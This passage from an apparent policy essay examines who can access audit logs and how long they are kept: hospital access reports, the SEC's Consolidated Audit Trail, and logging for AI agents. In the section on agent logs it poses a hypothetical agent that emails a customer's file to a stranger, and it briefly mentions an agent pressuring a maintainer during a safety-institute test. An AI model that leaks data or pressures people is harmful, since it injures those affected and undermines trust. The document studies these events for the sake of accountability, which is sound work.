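The proposal never became a rule. In HHS's *Request for Information on Modifying HIPAA Rules To Improve Coordinated Care* (2018), the department said commenters had overwhelmingly opposed the access report. It now agreed that the report would burden hospitals without giving patients meaningful information, and intended to withdraw the proposal. It also asked about having hospitals instead investigate when a patient asked about disclosures and report their findings, perhaps with names. A patient would probably find an answer more useful than a list,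 but the hospital would be investigating itself, and the patient would have no log to check its findings against.

HHS has since improved patients' access to their charts. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that a rule issued in November gives hospitals 15 days to respond to patients' requests for their records, down from 30. But a chart does not list the people who have read it. Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* (2026) lists the notable health privacy rules HHS planned for the year, and a rule on access reports is not among them.

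### Getting an audit log through a lawsuit

A patient who sues has a stronger position, because US courts let each side demand evidence from the other before trial, a stage known as discovery. But the patient's lawyer has to know to ask for the audit trail. Tewfik and colleagues explain that hospitals do not routinely supply it with the chart. A lawyer who requests the "complete medical record" may therefore receive thousands of pages that do not include the audit trail.

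In these cases, courts were generous to patients who asked for the log specifically. The test in *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* was whether there was "any possibility" that the patient's side wanted the information in good faith for use as evidence. The judges in *Vargas v. Lee* noted that the request covered only the period just after the operation, which suggests that a narrow request is easier to win. But the request in *Baker v. Geisinger Community Medical Center* covered access by any person for any purpose, including after the patient's discharge. The information it produced helped identify staff who may have been involved in the patient's care but did not appear in the notes.

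Hospitals have several reasons to resist producing audit logs. One is cost, which was estimated at $250,000 in *Miller v. Sauberman*, where the hospital needed outside help to produce the log. That argument can backfire, and Tewfik and colleagues say the hospital's outdated and poorly supported record system hurt its case.

Another is that the log contains much more than the patient knows to ask about. It may show that a doctor dismissed a warning about a drug, or opened an important note hours after a colleague wrote it. Hospitals also rightly complain that record systems log different amounts of detail, and that a log seldom covers everything staff did for a patient. A doctor who heard a test result over the phone may have no entry for it, and a jury could mistake the gap for neglect.

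### How a partial export can mislead

Hospitals rarely hand over a whole log, which would include other patients. Somebody exports part of it, and the choice of part can change the story. Suppose a patient collapses at home after a hospital visit, and the log for that day reads:

```
16:10 | lab system    | posted potassium result
16:12 | nurse RN-205  | viewed potassium result
16:40 | doctor DR-118 | viewed potassium result
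17:30 | doctor DR-118 | signed discharge note
18:00 | clerk CL-031  | recorded discharge
21:05 | doctor DR-118 | edited discharge note
```

Three reasonable-looking exports would each suggest something false:

| Export | Entries left out | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Additions and changes only | The two views of the result | Nobody looked at the result |
| Entries up to the discharge | The edit at 21:05 | The note is as the doctor first signed it |
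| Entries by the doctor only | The lab's, nurse's and clerk's entries | The result arrived just before 16:40 |

Every line in these exports is genuine, so a check for altered entries would find nothing wrong. Such an export isn't necessarily meant to deceive. The one with only additions and changes hurts the hospital, because it leaves out the proof that the doctor looked.

The patient's lawyer can guard against this by asking which filters the hospital used, how many entries each filter removed and which systems the search covered. The last question matters because if the doctor viewed a result in the laboratory's own software, a different log may have recorded it. Tewfik and colleagues pass on similar advice that hospitals should decide in advance what a "complete" record includes and check that the export function produces it. If the log has a tree structure like Crosby and Wallach's,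 with summaries that cover the fields in the search, the hospital can also prove that the entries it left out do not match the request. To check that proof, the patient's side needs a trustworthy copy of the log's root from before the dispute.

### Exchanges as keepers and subjects of the Consolidated Audit Trail

Brokers send their reports to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), so market regulators can read them without asking a broker for its log. The exchanges and FINRA run the CAT jointly, and the SEC uses it to regulate them. If an exchange handles orders improperly, some of the evidence will be in a database that the exchange partly controls.

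The exchanges tried and failed to let only senior SEC officials request early links between orders, which may be a small example of this conflict. The exchanges may simply have wanted to save money, since each early run takes computing time. But an organisation that pays for a record and also appears in it has two reasons to limit its use.

On 20 November, the SEC proposed ending this arrangement because of what it calls inefficiencies in the CAT's governance and funding (Newsroom America, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). According to Legis1, the SEC would take over ownership and operation from 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would fund the system instead of the industry. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule.

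Much of the industry had asked for something like this. *SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Lyudvig, 2026) traced the SEC's review to calls from SIFMA and FINRA to change the CAT's funding and oversight. When the SEC asked for views in April, both supported funding by Congress, as did the trading firm Citadel and the exchange operators Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX. Their support is unsurprising, since congressional funding would move the cost from the industry to taxpayers. They also expressed it months before the proposal appeared, so they were not endorsing everything in the proposal.

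The same groups had more specific concerns about who would run the system and who could read it. SIFMA suggested that FINRA CAT could operate the database. The staff might then hardly change, and the main difference would be who gave them instructions. Nasdaq and Cboe wanted every exchange and association with regulatory duties to have equal access to the data. Exchanges must police their own members' trading, and an exchange with less data than its rivals would do this less well. Legis1 advises lobbyists to consider whether exchanges would keep enough access, what the new reporting and clock rules would cost, and whether the handover should be phased.

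Control by the SEC would remove the exchanges' conflict of interest, but opponents can raise two weaknesses before the deadline. The record would depend on Congress renewing its budget. The SEC would also hold the log of its own staff's searches, so someone outside its enforcement division, such as the inspector general, would need to read that log.

People who are accused also need access to the record. A defence lawyer who follows Barkow and Riely's advice to look for omitted trades has to see all of the client's trades, not just those in the complaint.

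### Six parties with an interest in an agent's log

Suppose that Example Ltd's support agent, working on an instruction from Lee, emails the customer Kim's file to a stranger. Six parties might want to know what happened, and they start from very different positions:

| Party | What it can usually read | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI model | Text that passes through its own service | It cannot see the firm's other systems, and sees nothing if the firm runs the model itself |
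| Deploying company (Example Ltd) | Its own log of the agent's actions | Suppliers keep their own logs |
| User (Lee) | The conversation and the agent's report | The firm decides whether staff can see the full log |
| Affected outsider (Kim) | Perhaps nothing | Kim may not know that an agent was involved |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The client usually chooses the auditor and the scope |
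| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | It needs a reason to ask |

The deploying company has the fullest view and the most to lose. Lee may need the log almost as much as Kim does, to prove that the instruction was only to confirm a refund. The log won't help Lee if the company blames Lee and refuses to share it.

Outside review can help before it begins. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing for METR's review. But outsiders involved in such incidents depend on the organisation's goodwill to see the full record. The maintainer whom an agent pressured during the UK AI Security Institute's test could see the agent's messages on GitHub, but the transcripts were on the institute's machines. The public learned what was in them because the institute published its findings. A company facing a lawsuit has less reason to be that open.

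### What European law gives each party

The EU's AI Act requires the provider that develops a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it to each keep the automatic logs they control. Under Article 21, a regulator that gives its reasons can require the provider to hand over its logs. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them, such as a job rejection, but it does not entitle anyone to check the explanation against the log. The logging duties have been postponed, and they would probably not cover an ordinary customer-support agent.

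Kim would do better under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which lets people ask an organisation what it has done with their personal data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to an access log. A man who was both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches. He could have the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the employees' own rights had to be taken into account.

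By the same reasoning, Kim could probably find out when and why the agent opened the file. Naming software would not invade an employee's privacy, so the firm would have less reason to withhold the agent's identity than a bank has to withhold a clerk's. But the right covers only personal data about the person who asks. If an agent overloaded a small company's website with requests, the company would have no such right, because the GDPR protects only people.

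The EU's new product liability rules apply to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's log. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the defendant can try to rebut this. A company is then worse off if it has lost or withheld its log, which reverses the usual incentive. The rules cover physical and psychological injury, damage to property and the loss of private data files, but not a leak of confidential information on its own, so they would not help Kim.

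### What American state laws give

The new state AI laws mainly cover developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

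These laws give regulators, and in Illinois auditors, more information about the developer. They help someone in Kim's position much less, because Example Ltd does not develop frontier models and one misdirected file is not the kind of catastrophe the incident reports are meant for. Even when a report is due, the state receives a summary written by the developer instead of the underlying log.

Kim would probably have to sue and obtain the log through discovery, as patients do. But a patient knows which hospital treated them, and the court can be confident that a log exists, whereas Kim may not know that the file has gone astray, that an agent sent it or which company ran the agent. Before discovery, Kim's lawyer would have to describe what the firm did wrong in enough detail to avoid dismissal, and most of that detail is in the log.

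### Ways to give an outsider a route to the log

A firm could copy Denmark's letters. It already has a record of each agent's tasks, so its software could notify a customer whenever an agent opened the customer's file without a matching task. Kim would not have received such a notice, because the agent did have a task concerning Kim. The fault was in sending the file, so the firm would also need to send a notice whenever a file left the company.

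Notices cannot reach people the firm does not know, such as the stranger who received Kim's file or the maintainer of an open-source project. The agent's message to them could include the responsible company's name, an address for complaints and a hand-off identifier like H-3307. The recipient could then ask about one entry instead of demanding the whole log. With a tree-shaped log, the firm could supply that entry and prove it was genuine without revealing anything about its other customers.

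The firm could still refuse or answer selectively. HHS's idea of an investigation on request would work better if a regulator or an independent ombudsman read the log and told the outsider what it found. The outsider would then not have to interpret unfamiliar entries, and the firm could keep its instructions and customer data from a possible opponent. A law or contract would have to oblige the firm to open its log to the investigator. Investigations would not help when an operator leaves its name off its agent's message, because the outsider would not know whom to complain about.

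## Cost, retention and harm from the records themselves

An ombudsman can read a log only if somebody has paid to keep it. But when a log is kept for years, people with access can misuse the information it holds about everyone who appears in it. Designers of an audit trail have to consider both the cost of storage and the risk of misuse when deciding what to record and when to delete it.

### The price of recording every order

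In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA first budgeted more than $248 million for 2025, then cut that to $228 million in May and $188 million in November. They approved about $156 million for 2026, almost three times the SEC's 2016 estimate. Who should pay is also in dispute, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to divide the cost.

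The overrun happened mainly because markets produced far more events than planned. The plan assumed 58 billion records a day, but about 611 billion arrived each trading day in 2024. Much of the growth came from options, because options market makers keep revising their quotes. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

Meanwhile, the price of recording each event fell. The SEC's cost-cutting order of March 2026 gives the fees for cloud storage and computing, from which the last column follows:

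| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Fees per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

At 88 cents per million, one more event costs almost nothing, so it is easy to underestimate the total. The exchanges and FINRA projected that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would hold 820 to 830 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) in 2025, compared with 29 in the plan. A firm budgeting for an agent log could make the same mistake, since it can double the number of its agents much faster than its staff.

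### What investigators lose when old data goes

The CAT plan originally required six years of searchable data. The March order lets the exchanges and FINRA delete nearly everything after three years, and some kinds of data much sooner. They expect the deletions to save $23.5 million to $32 million a year. Other rules still apply to the records that brokers and exchanges keep for themselves:

| Record | How long it must last |
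|---|---|
| Orders and trades in the CAT | 3 years |
| Options market makers' quotes in the CAT | 6 months |
| Public options prices in the CAT | 6 months |
| Interim copies of CAT data | 15 days |
| A broker's own copy of what it reports | At least 3 years |
| An exchange's own records | At least 5 years |

The government generally has five years to bring a securities fraud case, so a regulator can still pursue a trader for something that happened four years ago, but the CAT may no longer have the orders. The SEC says regulators can get the data elsewhere, slightly less efficiently. That may be optimistic, because although the exchange should still have the cancelled orders, the broker may have deleted the record that ties them to a customer, and the electronic blue sheets never included cancelled orders.

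The exchanges and FINRA argue that regulators rarely need old data. From January to November 2025, only 750 of the 38,028 requests (2%) made with the CAT's targeted query tool concerned trades more than three years old. But brokers had joined the CAT in phases from 2020, so the older data was incomplete and less useful to search. A count of requests also doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

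Investigators can download the data before it expires if they already suspect someone, so expiry mainly affects cases that nobody notices for three years. In the insider-trading case against the investment banker and his friend, charges came at least three and a half years after the last trades.

The SEC could have chosen cheaper storage instead of deletion. In September 2025 it had allowed the exchanges and FINRA to move data from the fourth and fifth years into slow, inexpensive storage, and SIFMA asked it to consider such an archive again. The exchanges estimated that the archive would save $7.2 million to $9.8 million a year in cloud fees, and that deletion would save $8.8 million to $12 million. Deletion would therefore save about $2 million more a year, or a little over 1% of the 2026 budget. That seems worth paying to keep two more years of evidence for fraud cases.

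Deletion can also move costs instead of removing them. SIFMA warned that regulators who can't find old trades in the CAT will ask brokers for them. The exchanges and FINRA had already dropped a plan to save $70 million to $90 million a year because industry groups said parts of it would raise brokers' costs. The package the exchanges submitted was expected to save $55 million to $73 million.

### Taking names out of the CAT

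The SEC removed personal details from the CAT in three steps. In 2020 it stopped requiring social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it let brokers stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most American customers. In January 2026 it ended the collection of those details for everyone, including companies and foreign customers, and told the operator to delete what the CAT already held.

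The main argument for removing customers' personal details is that they could be stolen. A criminal who knows a customer's name, address and birth year may be able to impersonate them to a broker. FINRA told the SEC that it could oversee the market without holding these details on everybody. The SEC also cited the growth of cybercrime, with complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre rising from 351,937 in 2018 to 800,944 in 2022. But complaints about personal data breaches rose only about 16%, from 50,642 to 58,859, so the figures support the decision less than they first appear to.

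Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the change. It argued that regulators would take longer to identify wrongdoers, and that thieves could still steal the same information from banks and brokers. The SEC replied that the exchanges could at least remove the risk they controlled. It conceded that regulators might have to abandon some work because asking brokers for names would take too much effort, but said the delay does not generally hold up investigations seriously.

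Regulators still need customers' names, so the New York Stock Exchange's group told the SEC that its exchanges had gone back to sending brokers blue-sheet requests. Brokers have ten business days to reply, and the replies can include Social Security numbers in plain text. A thief who intercepted one reply would get details on far fewer people than the CAT once held, but the details would be more sensitive. The SEC has urged the exchanges and brokers to build a safer system for these requests.

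Removing names also protects customers less well against regulators than against thieves, because the CAT still gives each customer a lasting identifier. SIFMA pointed out that once a regulator learns whose identifier it is, it can follow all of that person's trading in shares and options indefinitely, even with no evidence of wrongdoing. The privacy risk begins when a regulator asks a broker for the name, though the New York Stock Exchange's group said the identifiers pose no such risk because they contain no personal information.

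### Misuse by people with access

In its 2026 concept release, the SEC asks how to stop a "bad actor" on its own staff or at an exchange from using the CAT to monitor someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". The plan already requires individual logins, limits on what each role can see, and a log of access. The question is still fair, because a dishonest investigator would pass all of these checks.

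*Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) describes a recent case involving an SEC system other than CAT. An employee, since retired, opened files on an active investigation from home without permission or any need to see them. According to the SEC's inspector general, she wanted to show her adult son that the agency was looking into the matter, and left the room while he read the screen. An image of the case system appeared on X on 10 May 2025. The son also sent people pictures of the laptop, one of which showed the contact details of an SEC employee assigned to the case. Federal prosecutors declined to charge either of them.

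The American Securities Association, which represents brokers and financial advisers, cited the case as a reason to abolish the CAT's customer identifiers. The case supports the association's general point that some people in a large group of users will break the rules, and Randall notes that the CAT must be able to serve at least 3,000 users at once. But the case is poor evidence for abolishing the identifiers, because the employee exposed a case file, and removing identifiers from the CAT would not have prevented that.

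Two other investigations show how information can leave a system. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2026) found that an SEC attorney had secretly recorded an interview with a whistleblower, transcribed it with an unauthorised AI application, and sent confidential information to the application from his personal email account. In another case, the office found that an enforcement attorney had sent more than 500 emails containing confidential information to or from a personal account over four years. Some of the emails identified whistleblowers. The attorney had taken more than a dozen training courses and received at least five warnings about the rules.

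These cases show the limits of training and of access logs, though not how common such behaviour is. Once a reader has copied a record into a personal account, the original system can't log who opens the copy. Deleting old CAT data can create the same problem. The SEC expects regulators who need data older than three years to download it and keep it themselves, or to ask for it elsewhere, so some of it may survive in many separate copies.

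In a case system, software could compare each access with the list of staff assigned to the case, and so catch an employee like the one who showed her son the files. This is explanation-based auditing applied to investigators instead of nurses. Market surveillance is harder because regulators have to search everyone's orders to find the suspicious ones. Data Boiler Technologies, a firm that commented on the CAT, wanted to bar surveillance searches until public market data or the exchanges' own analysis showed something irregular. But a trader who spoofs through two brokers may leave nothing in public data that connects the two sets of orders.

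A more practical rule would treat broad and narrow searches differently. A regulator could search the whole market for a pattern without naming a suspect, but would need a case number to look up one customer. A reviewer outside the enforcement staff would then check the narrow searches, since somebody with a grudge could open a case just to get a number. The SEC is also asking whether to publish how many people use the CAT and for what purposes, which would let outsiders notice a sudden rise in searches for individuals.

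### Measuring doctors by their clicks

Records can also harm the people whose work they document. Hospitals collected access logs to protect patients, but the same entries contain a detailed timetable of each doctor's day. *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2019) reviewed 85 studies that had used the logs. Researchers had estimated how long doctors spent on records, how long patients waited and how many hours trainees worked.

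Only nineteen of the studies (22%) reported any validation of their measures, and only nine (11%) compared the log with direct observation. In those comparisons, estimates from the log of the time a doctor spent in the record per patient visit ranged from 43% too high to 33% too low. Estimates of appointment length were somewhat better, from 29% too high to 14% too low.

One difficulty is that a log records moments, and somebody has to decide what happened between them. Take these invented entries:

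```
09:00 | doctor DR-118 | opened chart
09:02 | doctor DR-118 | viewed test results
09:09 | doctor DR-118 | began note
09:11 | doctor DR-118 | signed note
```

An analyst who treats any gap of more than five minutes as idle time will calculate that the doctor spent four minutes on the record. With a limit of ten minutes, the same entries give 11 minutes. During the gap, the doctor might have been studying the results, examining the patient or drinking coffee. In the studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, the gap that counted as idle time ranged from five minutes to six hours, depending on what the researchers wanted to measure. Fewer than half of the studies explained how the researchers had prepared the data.

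Such errors may do little harm in research. Four studies tested whether changing their assumptions affected their results, and none reported a significant difference. An average over hundreds of doctors can be useful even if many of the individual figures are wrong.

Audit log figures can mislead a manager who uses them to judge one doctor. Suppose two doctors each spend ten minutes with a worried patient. One types throughout, and the other turns away from the screen to talk. The second looks idle or slow in the log, depending on how the analyst treats gaps. The error depends on how each doctor works, so using the same method for everyone doesn't make the comparison fair.

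Staff may also change their behaviour once they know the log is being used to measure their workload. A doctor who wants to look busy can leave charts open or click through them occasionally, and these extra entries would mislead a privacy office trying to find out who had really read a patient's record. A hospital that wants to measure workload should check the log against observation and let doctors see and dispute their own figures.

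A firm could make the same mistake with its agents' logs, for example by counting how many tasks each employee gives the support agent. An employee could double their count by splitting every job in two.

### What a full agent log would contain

An agent's full log reveals more than a hospital's access log. The hospital entry shows that a nurse opened a medication list, but an agent's log may include the list itself, the instruction, the agent's reasoning and the email it wrote. It also contains material from every system the agent used, so a thief might find parts of the customer database, the mail server and the payment system in one log without having to break into all three.

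Passwords are a particular danger. An employee may paste one into an instruction, or a tool may return one in its result. The logging software should replace passwords and access keys with a label before it writes the entry, since an auditor almost never needs the password itself. Software can recognise a key with a standard format, but it will probably miss a sentence like "the password is my dog's name and the year we got him". So the firm has to assume that some passwords and keys will get into the log, and limit how long they stay there.

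The amount of storage is easy to estimate. If agents make n tool calls a day, each record takes b bytes and the firm keeps it for d days, the log needs

n × b × d bytes

Suppose the agents make a million calls a day. A short record might take 512 bytes, as in the Agent Flight Recorder, and the inputs and results might take another 20 kilobytes, which is an assumption:

| What the firm keeps | For how long | Storage |
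|---|---|---|
| Short records | 6 years | 1.1 terabytes |
| Inputs and results | 90 days | 1.8 terabytes |
| Inputs and results | 6 years | 44 terabytes |

Even the last row is a modest amount of data for a firm whose agents make a million calls a day. But one design choice can make it much larger. At each step, the software usually sends the model the whole history of the task again. If the firm saves everything the model reads at every step, it saves the first result over and over. For a task with m calls of equal size, the number of pieces it stores is

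1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1) / 2

With 50 calls, the log stores 1,275 pieces instead of 50, and the 44 terabytes become about 1,100. The firm can avoid this by storing each piece once and referring to it by its hash in later entries. Screenshots are harder to shrink. If an agent saves a 500-kilobyte screenshot with each call, a million calls a day would fill 45 terabytes in 90 days.

For most firms, then, saving money is a weak reason to delete the text of an agent's log, and protecting the people mentioned in it is a much better one. Cost matters more for the CAT, which handles hundreds of thousands of times as many events.

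### Short records for years, full content for months

A firm can reduce the danger by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. The periods in this example are suggestions:

| Part of the log | Contents | Kept for | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short records | Person, agent, action, customer number, recipient, policy result, approval and hashes | 6 years | Auditors |
| Full content | Instructions, files, results, drafts and the agent's reasoning | 90 days | Named investigators with a case number |
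| Held content | Full content connected to a complaint or a flagged action | Until the case ends | The investigators on that case |
| Access log | Every search of the other parts, with the reader and case number | 6 years | A reviewer outside the investigation team |

Keeping records for six years would cover the longest delays in the cases described earlier, almost five years both at UC Davis and in Sarao's case. Investigators in both cases needed to know who did what and when, the kind of information short records contain.

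A firm can still use short records to settle some disputes after deleting the full content. Suppose a customer complains two years later about the email Ortiz approved and forwards a copy. The firm has deleted its own text, but an auditor can check the customer's copy against the hash 51fa in the approval entry. The check works only if the copy is identical to the original and the firm has kept any secret random value it added before hashing.

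The 90-day limit is the riskiest part of the design. Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth incident, and under a 90-day rule it would already have deleted the transcript. A firm should keep full content for longer, perhaps two years, when an agent can make payments or reach the open internet. It could also keep a random sample of ordinary runs to test new searches on old data.

A dishonest firm could use the retention limit to let embarrassing content expire. To prevent this, the software should stop the deletion as soon as a complaint arrives, without waiting for a manager's decision. It should also log each deletion, so that an auditor can tell whether the firm deleted content on schedule or just after a complaint.

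The short records can still cause harm after the firm deletes the content. A list of the people an agent emailed could reveal that an employee was in touch with a divorce lawyer or a cancer clinic. The firm should use customer numbers instead of names where it can, and should log searches of the short records as carefully as searches of the full text. If the firm has an AI model review its agents' logs, the access log should show which entries the model read and who asked it to read them.
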